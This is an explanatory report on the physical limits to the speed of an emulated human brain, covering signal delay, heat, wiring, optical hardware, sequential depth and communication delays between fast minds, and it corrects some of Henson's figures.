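# Physical limits on how fast a mind can run

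## What it means to run a mind faster

The laws of nature limit how fast any machine could do what a human brain does. The study of these limits grew out of whole brain emulation, the idea of a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. Nobody has built such a model of a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the goal a few decades away. A program has no fixed speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, count an emulation as successful if it produces the same outward behaviour as the original, "possibly with a speed difference". Electronic parts switch and transmit signals far faster than nerve cells do, so several writers have concluded that an emulated brain could run thousands or even millions of times faster than a living one.

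The speed factor k is the number of seconds of a mind's activity that a machine computes in one second of clock time. A living brain has k = 1. A model that takes an hour to compute one second of neural activity has k = 1/3600. At k = 1,000, a forty-year career would take about two weeks, and at k = 1,000,000, about twenty minutes.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces an illustration from the book in which the reader's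 mind runs at k = 10,000 while a friend drops a teacup. The cup seems to fall towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. That estimate is a little too long, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at k = 10,000.

### Speed and throughput

Adding processors to a machine raises its throughput, the total number of operations per second across all processors, but may not make any of its thinking finish sooner. The speed factor grows only if a single chain of thought, in which each step needs the result of the step before, finishes sooner. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one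 would alone.

*Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, describes a case in which speed and throughput differ by a factor of a thousand. It estimates that one graphics processor from 2021 has enough raw computing power to run a brain-sized neural circuit at the brain's own pace, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the circuit. An operator would therefore need about 1,000 processors to fit it in, which would have enough computing power to run about 1,000 copies at once. Together the copies would do as much thinking as a thousand brains, but each would still think at the speed of a living person (k = 1).

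High speed can substitute for high throughput more easily than throughput can substitute for speed. A mind at k = 1,000 could do the tasks of a thousand people one after another and finish when they did, but a thousand people generally cannot divide a single proof among themselves and finish it a thousand times sooner. *Superintelligence 5* considers the objection that groups combine varied knowledge and approaches, and answers that a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times. That seems right for methods, but less obviously so for knowledge that a fast mind has to collect from an outside world running at its ordinary pace.

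Below, "faster" always means a higher speed factor. A million emulations running at k = 1 in a data centre would be an enormous workforce, but none of them would be a fast mind.

### An assumption about minds

Calling a sped-up emulation a fast mind assumes that the same computation, run faster, still supports the same mind, with the same thoughts in the same order. Some philosophers doubt that a computer program could have experiences at all. Those who grant that it could disagree about how a higher speed would affect its experience of time. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) points out that time would presumably seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to an emulation run at high clock speed, because its way of perceiving the world would be normal for it. Mogensen also argues that no known account of subjective duration makes it plausible that a pain is worse for being subjectively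 longer.

The same physical limits apply whether or not the machine has a mind, because signals have to cross it and heat has to leave it. The speed factor also applies either way, since it measures how quickly the machine computes seconds of brain activity.

### The reference emulation

How fast a mind can run also depends on what counts as running it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. By 2025,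 work on emulation had got as far as the fruit fly, for which Shiu and colleagues built a simplified model of some 127,400 neurons joined by their mapped connections, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

The distinction between simulation and emulation matters for speed because a simulation may reach the right output by a shortcut, and limits derived from the brain's own steps would then not apply to it. An emulation has to go through those steps. The worked example throughout this report is therefore an emulated human brain, called the reference emulation. It keeps the brain's parallel structure, so the machine carries out simultaneously whatever the brain does simultaneously.

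| Property | Value at k = 1 | Plausible range | At speed factor k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 10–20 W | 20 × k W, if the energy per event stays the same |
| Volume | 1.3 litres | 1.0–1.4 litres | the same, unless the machine shrinks |
| Longest signal path | 0.1 m | 0.09–0.17 m | the same, unless the machine shrinks |
| Time to cross that path | 10 ms | 1–100 ms | 10/k ms |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³–10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ × k |
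| Time step | 1 ms | 0.1–10 ms | 1/k ms |

The power figure is the best established. An adult brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* and about 415 according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, or 19 and 20 watts. *Synapses* gives the brain's oxygen consumption as 49 millilitres a minute, which at roughly 20 joules per millilitre is 16 watts. *Brain Efficiency* uses a figure of 10 watts. These figures for the living brain are a reference point for machines, which might need far more power to do the same job or, in principle, less.

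Zanichelli and colleagues give the brain's volume as 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, and its typical dimensions as 140 millimetres across, 167 from front to back and 93 in height. A straight line from front to back can therefore measure 0.17 metres, so the round figure of 0.1 metres for the path is low, but by less than a factor of two.

The crossing time is much less certain. Ten milliseconds for 0.1 metres implies a signal speed of 10 metres per second, but speeds vary greatly between nerve fibres. *Scales*, a chapter of the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, gives a range of 0.5 to 120 metres per second, which means a signal could take anywhere from a fifth of a second to just under a millisecond to cover the same distance. Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts the delays in a human brain at between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds. An emulation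 must deliver every signal on time, including those that travel along the fastest fibres. If some of these cross the whole brain in 1 millisecond and their timing matters, a speed-up limit calculated from 10 milliseconds is ten times too high.

A synaptic event is the arrival of one nerve impulse, or spike, at one synapse, the junction where a neuron passes its signal to another. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, by multiplying its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron. The evidence for such low firing rates comes mainly from the brain's limited energy supply. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

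Other estimates are higher. Martins and colleagues, whom Carlsmith also quotes, estimated 4.3 × 10¹⁵. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, although such recordings may over-represent the more active cells. An average of 10 spikes per second, which Carlsmith thinks possible but too high, would bring the total to 10¹⁶.

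The reference figure of 10¹⁵ events per second is thus at the top of Carlsmith's own range. It is a cautious choice, because if the brain has fewer events, the machine has less to do, and the limits on energy and heat would allow a higher k. At 10¹⁵ events per second, the brain's 20 watts come to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event, including the energy it uses to keep its cells alive. The count also assumes that the machine works on a synapse only when a spike arrives there. A machine that updated each of 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would perform 10¹⁸ updates for each second of mental activity, a thousand times as many.

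The time step is the interval at which the machine recomputes the network's state from its state one step earlier. With a step of 1 millisecond, one second of mental activity takes 1,000 consecutive steps. Sandberg and Bostrom assign 1,000 steps per second to a model of individual spiking neurons, 100 to a coarser model that groups neurons into populations, and 10,000 to a finer one that tracks the electrical state of separate parts of each neuron. Carlsmith reports that an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured a level of detail between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, which in their table means steps of 1 to 0.1 milliseconds.

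A longer step could lose the timing of spikes, even though real neurons, as Hanson observes, usually seem to need at least 20 milliseconds to react. Some human neurons can briefly fire at 453 spikes per second, one every 2.2 milliseconds, and a step of 10 milliseconds would merge several of their spikes into one. Choosing too short a step is a larger danger. The most detailed level on the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use requires steps of a microsecond or less, and a machine that reaches k = 1,000 with millisecond steps would reach only k = 1 with microsecond steps at the same number of steps per second.

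The reference emulation leaves out the simulated body and surroundings that an emulated brain would need. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, compared with 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons. Both amounts grow in proportion to k, so the environment remains a small part of the computation at any speed.

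### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

Much of what limits brain models today has little to do with the laws of nature. For models on the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth of the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. They estimate that a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, while the largest single graphics processor they mention holds 288 gigabytes. Engineers can overcome such bottlenecks with better or larger machines, but they cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

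Some limits depend on both physics and engineering. Heat flows according to fixed laws, but how much of it a cooling system removes also depends on the system's materials, coolant and shape, so any figure holds only for a stated design. Hanson is mainly concerned with an economic threshold, the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulation still rises roughly in proportion to its speed. That speed may be well below what physics allows.

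Several physical limits apply to the reference emulation. A signal takes at least the distance divided by the speed of light to cross the machine, and this signal delay restricts k for a machine of a given size. Sequential depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, sets a minimum time that extra processors cannot shorten. Switching devices give off heat, and the heat flux, the heat that must leave through each unit of surface per second, rises with k unless each operation uses less energy. The Landauer bound states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Reversible computing, in which the machine could undo every step, avoids that minimum by erasing nothing, but it keeps its other losses low only by switching slowly. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time, dependent on the available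 energy, for any system to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it.

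## Signal delay and the size of the system

Light travels at about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second (c), so a signal needs at least L/c seconds to cross a machine of width L. The living brain takes 10 milliseconds to deliver the signal, so the reference emulation has 10/k milliseconds. If delivery takes longer, the signal arrives late relative to the rest of the emulated brain, and neurons that should respond to it fire at the wrong time or not at all.

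The highest possible speed factor is the brain's own crossing time, T, divided by the machine's:

k ≤ T / (L/c)

Light crosses 0.1 metres in a third of a nanosecond, and 10 milliseconds is about 30 million times as long. The limit for a machine the size of the brain is therefore k = 3 × 10⁷, and at that speed a year of mental activity would take about one second. Signals on a typical circuit board travel at roughly half the speed of light, which halves the limit to 1.5 × 10⁷. They can be slower still inside a chip. Sandberg's essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes a tenth of the speed of light for a microprocessor, which would lower the limit to 3 × 10⁶.

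If the machine has the same dimensions as the brain, the path length cancels out and the limit is the ratio of the machine's signal speed to the nerve fibre's. Faster fibres therefore give a lower limit. At 120 metres per second, the top of Hanson's range, k could be at most 2.5 × 10⁶.

Measurements suggest that 10 milliseconds is a reasonable middle value for the time a signal takes to pass between the two halves of the brain. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* cites delays of 4 to 11 milliseconds in rats and describes those measured in humans as comparable. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, reanalysed crossing times that other researchers had calculated from nerve fibre thickness in 15 primates. For a fibre of median thickness, the time exceeded 25 milliseconds in about a quarter of the animals, and for the thickest fibres it exceeded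 5 milliseconds in two thirds. Recordings may make the brain look faster than it is. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, they often pick up mainly the fast fibres, even though slow and fast ones can link the same two regions.

The machine could be smaller or larger than a brain, and the limit is inversely proportional to its width. A machine a tenth as wide as a brain has a limit ten times higher, 3 × 10⁸.

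| Width of the machine | Light crosses it in | Highest k at light speed | Highest k at half light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.033 ns | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 10 cm (reference emulation) | 0.33 ns | 3 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| 10 m | 33 ns | 3 × 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| 300 m | 1 µs | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 km | 10 ms | 1 | 0.5 |

A machine one centimetre wide would have a thousandth of the brain's volume, about 1.3 millilitres. If it held 10¹⁵ synapses, each would have a cube about 110 nanometres on a side, including wiring. The machine would also have only a hundredth of the brain's surface area for shedding heat. At the other end of the table, a machine nearly as wide as the Moon could still run a human brain at its ordinary speed.

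Today's data centres fall well short of these limits for their size. Bennett puts a typical round trip between two of their computers at a few microseconds, which would limit an emulation spread across them to a k of roughly 10,000. Light would need about a fifth of a microsecond to travel 30 metres and back, so most of that delay comes from the equipment, and better engineering could reduce it.

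### How large a coordinated system can be

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (a Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg divides the time a signal needs to cross the system by the time one component needs for a single step. If the ratio is well below 1, every component can receive the latest results from every other before its next step. If it is far above 1, components take many steps using old information. Sandberg estimates the ratio at about 0.3 for a microprocessor with nanosecond steps and between 0.1 and 10 for the human brain.

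*Matrioshka Brains*, a set of lecture notes on Sandberg's earlier work, gives a brain's ratio of crossing time to step duration as 1, assuming a width of 10 centimetres, steps of 1 millisecond and signals at 100 metres per second. The reference emulation has slower signals and a ratio of 10. A message takes ten steps to cross the emulated brain, so the machine has ten steps to deliver it. Running the emulation faster leaves the ratio unchanged as long as the steps and the crossing time shrink in proportion. The crossing time cannot fall below L/c, so once it reaches that limit, shorter steps raise the ratio.

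Sandberg turns this into a size limit by asking for a ratio of about 1. A signal needs 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R. If it has to arrive within one step of length t, the radius can be at most

R = tc/2

or half of that, tc/4, if the sender also needs a reply within the step. With steps of one nanosecond, the radius comes to 15 centimetres, or 7.5 with a reply. With steps of a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) it is about 0.1 micrometres, far smaller than a living cell. A planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres needs steps of 0.04 seconds, so it can take only 25 of them per second. These are worst cases, since the average distance between two random points in a sphere is only slightly more than its radius, and a typical message therefore takes about half as long as the slowest.

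A brain model that computes 1,000 steps per second of mental activity runs a million times faster than a brain (k = 10⁶) if each step takes a nanosecond. In that time, a signal could travel between any two points in a sphere 30 centimetres across, whereas a brain's signals cannot always cross it in the equivalent millisecond. If signal delay were the only limit, a machine considerably larger than a head could therefore run at this speed. A planet-sized machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could run a human brain at only a quarter of its normal speed if signals had to cross the machine within 10 milliseconds of mental time.

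A single component also cannot work as a unit if its step is shorter than the time a signal takes to cross it. Sandberg calculates that components of size r, running as fast as this limit allows, could perform c/r⁴ computations per second in each unit of volume. Halving their size would multiply this rate by 16, because eight times as many would fit into the same space and each could run twice as fast.

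### Why wiring takes over

Packing components closely is harder than these figures suggest, because connections take up a large part of any brain-like machine. Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, described an imaginary planet-sized computer called Zeus, built from diamond-like carbon. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives its diameter as 18,000 kilometres and its mass as 1.8 times that of the Earth. The processors and memory would occupy a surface layer only 1.35 kilometres thick. Optical links between them would fill the interior, more than 99.9% of the volume, even though Sandberg assumed that only one link in a hundred would be long-range.

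This result follows from geometry. Suppose a builder doubles a machine's width without changing the spacing of its nodes. The machine now has eight times as many nodes, and each node's long links are twice as long. The links therefore need sixteen times as much space, but the machine has only eight times the volume. At some width, the links no longer fit between the nodes, and the builder has to move the nodes apart, which lengthens the links again.

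Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, derive how this process ends. They assume that each of N neurons sends one long fibre of thickness D to another part of the brain. If such fibres take up most of the space, the brain's volume is about N × L × D², where L is both the average fibre length and the width of the brain. Since the volume is also about L³, the width must be

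L = D × √N

A brain with a hundred times as many neurons is then ten times as wide and has a thousand times the volume, so the share left for anything other than long fibres falls to a tenth of what it was. Zeus is an extreme case. Its nodes are on the outside and its links are inside. *The connectivity of the brain* compares the volume of wiring needed for this arrangement and two others, one that mixes neurons and fibres together and one that runs the fibres beneath a sheet of neurons, as in the human cortex.

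In a living brain, thicker fibres conduct faster but take up more room, and in Wen and Chklovskii's model these two effects on delay cancel out. The delay then depends only on the number of neurons and on how quickly speed rises with thickness, which they assume is 5 metres per second for each micrometre. This gives a delay of about 20 milliseconds for the 10¹⁰ neurons of the human neocortex and about 0.6 milliseconds for the 10⁷ of a mouse. They consider both figures accurate only to within a factor of ten.

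Optical links, by contrast, do not get much faster when they are made thicker, so an engineer would choose the thinnest links possible. For 10¹⁰ optical links, each one micrometre thick, the formula gives a machine 10 centimetres wide, about the size of the reference emulation. A machine ten times narrower would need links a tenth of a micrometre thick. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) points out that optical devices are difficult to make smaller than the wavelength of their light. The infrared light used in this kind of hardware has a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres, so the tenfold reduction in the table above may be out of reach for a machine that gives every neuron its own optical link.

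Metal wires can be thinner, but dense direct wiring adds resistance and capacitance, which slow the signals down. Most electronic chips modelled on the brain avoid this by letting many neurons share a line. In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, Shainline (2018) observes that signals then have to queue for the line, and that the wait grows with the number of neurons and their firing rate. An emulation at high k would lengthen these queues, because every neuron would fire k times as often per second of clock time.

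### Frequency and size in light-based hardware

Shainline, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes to combine electronic neurons with optical communication. The limit on size in this proposal comes from the rhythms in which groups of neurons fire together. One neuron can help another to fire in the same cycle only if its signal arrives before the cycle ends. For signals of speed v and a rhythm of f cycles per second, the two can therefore be at most

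d = v/f

apart. Shainline tests this on the human cortex. Signals there travel at about 2 metres per second, and the theta rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second is thought to help combine information from across the cortex. At 6 cycles per second the formula gives a distance of 33 centimetres. A sheet of cortex of that width would hold about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, close to the 1.6 × 10¹⁰ that the human cortex contains. The agreement is striking, although a choice of 4 or 8 cycles instead of 6 would have changed the predicted number by a factor of about two in either direction.

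A network that signals with light could keep a common rhythm of a million cycles per second across 300 metres, the width of a large data centre. At the brain's theta frequency, it could extend over the surface of the Earth. Shainline calculates that a light-based network could keep about ten billion times as many synapses in one rhythm as a network using nerve fibres, even though its synapses are much larger.

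A rhythm of a million cycles per second is about 170,000 times faster than theta, but the table above gives a k of only 10,000 for a machine 300 metres wide. The figures differ because Shainline allows a signal one whole theta cycle to cross the system, about 170 milliseconds in brain time, while the limit for the reference emulation is 10 milliseconds. An emulation has to reproduce the delays of the brain it copies, so the 10-millisecond limit applies to it. A mind designed from scratch could run about 17 times faster in a machine of the same width if it needed to complete only one exchange per theta cycle.

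The size of Shainline's components also matters. Each synapse occupies a square about 19 micrometres wide, so the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses that Shainline attributes to the human cortex would cover almost 60,000 square metres if laid out flat. Light takes 0.8 microseconds to cross a square of that area, which limits k to about 12,500. Stacking the layers would shorten the distances and raise the limit. Still, fast components do not guarantee a fast mind, because if they are bulky, the longer distances offset much of the gain from light-speed signals.

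### Fast regions and slow links

All these limits depend on how closely the distant parts of a mind have to work together. Comparisons between species give mixed evidence on this. *The brain timewise* reports that brain rhythms have kept similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 17,000. If large brains could tolerate longer delays, one might expect their rhythms to be slower. But the review suggests other explanations that would not require the whole brain to stay closely coordinated, including the properties of individual neurons and small circuits and the speed at which muscles contract, which is similar in all mammals.

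Some rhythms do slow down in larger brains. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* reports that the theta rhythm in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, runs at about 5 to 12 cycles per second in mice and rats but at 3 to 7 in cats and primates. It also reports a rhythm of about 2 cycles per second in humans during learning, and suggests that this rhythm helps distant regions communicate while faster local activity continues within it. In the primate data that Bennett reanalysed, the largest brain had 148 times the mass of the smallest, and signals took about three times as long to cross between its hemispheres. Larger brains evidently work with longer delays, but they also evolved and developed with them, so an adult human brain would not necessarily work normally if someone lengthened only its long-distance delays.

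The brain's wiring is already a compromise of this kind. Wen and Chklovskii estimate that if every neuron in the human neocortex were directly connected to every other, the extra wiring would make the brain so large that signals would take several seconds to cross it. Real brains have dense connections only within small regions and few between them. If the delay is limited to about one millisecond, a fully connected group can have at most around 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column (a small vertical section of the cortex).

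Sandberg suggests that larger systems could extend this principle through a hierarchy of units. Components within each unit would stay synchronised, and the units would exchange results more slowly. For the reference emulation, suppose each unit is one millimetre wide and its internal signals take 1 millisecond in the living brain. Light crosses a millimetre in 3.3 picoseconds, so signal delay would allow the unit to run at k = 3 × 10⁸. Signals crossing the whole machine, which is 10 centimetres wide, could keep pace only up to k = 3 × 10⁷, so a message from the other side would reach the unit after the equivalent of 100 milliseconds instead of 10.

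Any task that one unit can do alone would take such a mind a tenth of the time. It would gain no speed on tasks in which distant regions must repeatedly respond to one another, since each exchange would take as long as before. Between exchanges, the units would also work with information that was ten times more out of date by their own clocks. Recognising a simple shape might be mostly local, while a decision that draws on sight, memory and language probably is not. An emulation also has to copy the brain's timing, so a machine with altered relative delays would be running a modified brain.

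Whether the modified brain would still have a single stream of experience is a harder question. Bennett argues that a unified moment of consciousness may require its ingredients to be present at the same instant and the places that hold them to exchange signals, in both directions, within a short window of time. If so, the diameter of the system can be at most

D = κ × v × θ

where v is the signal speed, θ the length of the window and κ a number that depends on how the parts are connected. It is 1 if every part exchanges signals with a central hub and ½ if every part does so directly with every other. At speed factor k, the window shrinks to θ/k. With a window of 20 milliseconds and direct exchange between all parts, a machine 10 centimetres wide could reach k = 3 × 10⁷ before it failed the test. This matches the crossing-time limit because a round trip in 20 milliseconds is the same as a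 single trip in 10.

The hierarchical machine described above, with its units running ten times faster still, would fail. In Bennett's view, it would be "a bigger committee", whose members take turns and never share a single moment. A longer window might not help, because the patterns of activity that make up a moment in the human brain last only about 10 to 100 milliseconds.

Bennett acknowledges that his argument depends on its premises. The evidence includes studies in which images produced brief synchrony between distant parts of the cortex when people consciously saw them, but not when they didn't. In other studies, responses to magnetic stimulation stayed local during deep sleep. These findings link human consciousness with long-range coordination, but they do not prove that experience needs every ingredient to be present at one instant. If each ingredient only has to occur at some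 point within the window, Bennett's limit on size disappears. He objects that, without further restrictions, this weaker condition would allow almost anything to count as conscious, including rivers and weather systems.

### Delays between minds

When the parts of a system are very far apart, it is hard to argue on any account that they form a single mind. Shainline considers filling the asteroid belt with light-based hardware and concludes that, with delays of several seconds or more between asteroids, each would think separately. The asteroids would form a community, exchanging messages much as people talk to each other.

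The same formula describes the delay that members of such a community would experience. If a message takes d seconds by the clock, a mind running at speed factor k experiences k × d seconds before it arrives. Within the reference emulation, k × d has to stay below 10 milliseconds, but two people in conversation can tolerate perhaps a second or two.

Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlement, uses this reasoning in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* to argue that fast minds would live close together. He assumes that uploaded humans would compete to think faster and soon reach k = 10⁶. He then calculates how long they would wait for replies from various distances, but several of the figures are wrong.

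| Distance between the two minds | Round trip by the clock | Wait at k = 1,000 | Wait at k = 10⁶ | Henson's figure for k = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 2 µs | 2 ms | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 0.13 s | 2.2 minutes | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| Earth and Moon | 2.6 s | 43 minutes | 30 days | 2 months |
| Opposite sides of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years | 2,169 years |
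| 10 light years | 20 years | 20,000 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The figure for the Earth is about double the correct value. Henson correctly calculates that light would take 2/15 of a second to travel the 40,000 kilometres around the planet. This is already the time for a round trip between opposite sides, which are 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. Henson probably took it for the one-way time and doubled it. The same mistake would explain the figure for the Moon, but not the one for the Earth's orbit, which is 34 times the correct value. In practice the wait on Earth might be closer to two days, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in empty space.

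Henson's main conclusion still holds after these corrections because it depends on the distance at which a reply takes two subjective seconds. At k = 10⁶ this is 300 metres. Henson imagines a hollow sphere of that diameter covered with a single layer of minds, each in a cube 10 centimetres wide, which would fit about 28 million. Every tenfold increase in speed makes the sphere's diameter ten times smaller and its surface a hundred times smaller, so a community could have 2.8 billion members at k = 10⁵ but only 2,800 at k = 10⁸. However, a brain emulation running at k = 10⁸ could not fill a 10-centimetre cube, because it would have to be about 3 centimetres wide or less for its own signals to arrive in time.

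Quantum entanglement cannot get around the delay, though some readers of Henson's essay hoped it would. Measuring one of two entangled particles does not change the statistics of measurements on the other, so it cannot carry a message. Henson suggests instead that a person could move into an empty machine near the other party. This would spare them the wait between replies, although copying a mind across a long distance takes at least as long as sending a signal.

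Henson's prediction that long waits would keep fast minds from spreading out is less certain. One reader pointed out that such minds could manage many projects at once, much as Magellan's backers had other business during the three-year voyage around the world. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* likewise questions the claim that fast civilisations would lose interest in the outside world. A civilisation organised as a hierarchy could be large and slow as a whole, so that outside events moved at a convenient pace for it even if they seemed frozen to its individual members. The members could also change speed when needed. A mind that slowed from k = 10⁶ to k = 1 would wait less than three subjective seconds for a reply from the Moon.

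## Steps that must happen in order, and the speeds brain models have reached

If signal delay were the only limit, the reference emulation could run at k = 3 × 10⁷. At that speed, the machine would have 33 picoseconds to compute each millisecond of brain activity, enough for about 22 switching operations in a row in the fastest electronic circuits. Computing what a neuron does next takes many more. Processors can share much of this work, but some steps must happen one after another. The number of these steps is called the sequential depth.

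Adding up the inputs of a neuron with 10,000 synapses shows how sequential depth differs from total work. The total work is 9,999 additions, which a single processor would have to do one after another. Five thousand processors could add the inputs in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 14 rounds, which is the sequential depth. More processors would not help as long as each addition combines only two numbers.

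Suppose a brain model advances in steps of length b, and the machine computes each one with n device steps in a row, each lasting t seconds. The speed factor is then

k = b / (n × t)

The table uses n = 10,000, Hanson's assumption in *Scales*. A device step of 1 nanosecond corresponds to a one-gigahertz processor, and 1.5 picoseconds is the fastest switching time Hanson cites.

| Brain step | k at 1 ns per device step | k at 1.5 ps per device step |
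|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 | 6,700 |
| 1 ms (reference emulation) | 100 | 67,000 |
| 20 ms | 2,000 | 1.3 million |

The last row uses 20 milliseconds, the time real neurons usually seem to need to react, and assumes that 10,000 device steps can compute the whole reaction. A model with 1-millisecond steps updates the neuron 20 times in that period, and if each update takes 10,000 device steps, the reaction takes 200,000. Which of the two rows applies therefore depends on how often the emulation has to take account of new inputs while a neuron is still reacting to earlier ones.

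*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up simulations of a widely used model of a small patch of cortex. One team ran the model on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for brain models with steps of 1 millisecond, and found that it needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds to reproduce the network's activity accurately. A whole-brain model might work with longer steps. If it doesn't, the first row of the table applies.

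The estimate of 10,000 device steps is close to what a real machine needs. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current speed record for the same patch of cortex, k = 22.7. Each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds took 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 cycles of the processors' 1.85-gigahertz clock. This includes passing spikes between processors, which took longer than updating the neurons. The simulated neurons were very simple. Their voltage rises with each input, leaks away over time and triggers a spike at a fixed threshold. More realistic neurons would need more cycles, while circuits built for this one task might need fewer.

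Very fast device steps help only if the data is close by, because light travels less than half a millimetre in 1.5 picoseconds. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a processor running instructions one at a time, with its memory spread over a square 10 centimetres wide, could do only a few billion operations per second if each needed a value from a random place in that memory. A round trip of 10 centimetres each way takes 0.67 nanoseconds at the speed of light, so a chain of 10,000 such lookups would take 6.7 microseconds. If a brain step takes 1 millisecond, that limits k to about 150, however fast the switches are.

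### Why extra processors stop helping

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the sequential part of a task limits how much parallel processors can speed it up. If a fraction s of the running time on one processor is sequential, N processors finish the task sooner by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

However large N becomes, this factor stays below 1/s. A task that is 1% sequential can run at most 100 times faster than on a single processor. Senk and colleagues stress that this speedup differs from the speed factor. A simulation that improves from k = 1/10,000 to k = 1/100 has a speedup of 100 but is still much slower than a brain.

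The arithmetic in a brain model is almost entirely parallel, because all neurons can update simultaneously. The sequential part is mainly waiting. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *OACM* that a neuron cannot safely advance until the machine has confirmed that all the spikes due in the previous period have arrived. If one processor would need C seconds to calculate a brain step, and exchanging spikes takes w seconds, N processors need C/N + w seconds. Adding processors shrinks only C/N, so k can never exceed b/w.

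Senk and colleagues give figures for several such delays. A message between two computers takes about 5 microseconds on an older type of high-speed network and 0.5 on a modern one. With brain steps of 0.1 milliseconds and one exchange per step, these delays alone limit k to 20 on the older network and 200 on the modern one. Graphics processors add a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds per routine, because the main processor has to start each routine separately. One popular simulator starts four routines per step, so its k cannot exceed about 10 on graphics processors.

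Adding processors can also increase the waiting time, well before every neuron has its own processor. Schöfmann and colleagues set their record with four chips, the smallest number that could hold the network. With eight chips, k fell to 15.6. The four chips had 5,888 processor cores in total, so each core handled only about 13 neurons, and halving the number of neurons per core saved less time than the longer communication paths added.

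The rate at which data can be delivered can also limit speed. Suppose that running a brain at k = 1 takes 10 units of arithmetic and 1 unit of data per second. Each computer can do 10 units of arithmetic per second, and all of them share a memory that can deliver 10 units of data per second. Reaching k = 2 takes two computers. If each needs the state of the whole brain at every step, each must receive 2 units of data per second, or 4 in total. Three computers at k = 3 need 9 units, and four at k = 4 would need 16, which is more than the memory can deliver. The data needed per second grows as k², so k cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. If every computer had its own incoming link with a capacity of 10 units per second, the limit would rise to k = 10, but adding more computers would not raise it further.

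These numbers are invented, and the assumption that every computer needs all the data at every step is too pessimistic for a brain, because nerve signals are slow. At 10 metres per second, a signal travels one centimetre in a millisecond. If each computer emulates a cube of brain tissue about that size, signals can reach it during one step only from adjacent cubes, so it needs data directly from only those cubes. The amount of data each computer exchanges is then proportional to the surface area of its cube, while the amount of arithmetic is proportional to the cube's volume.

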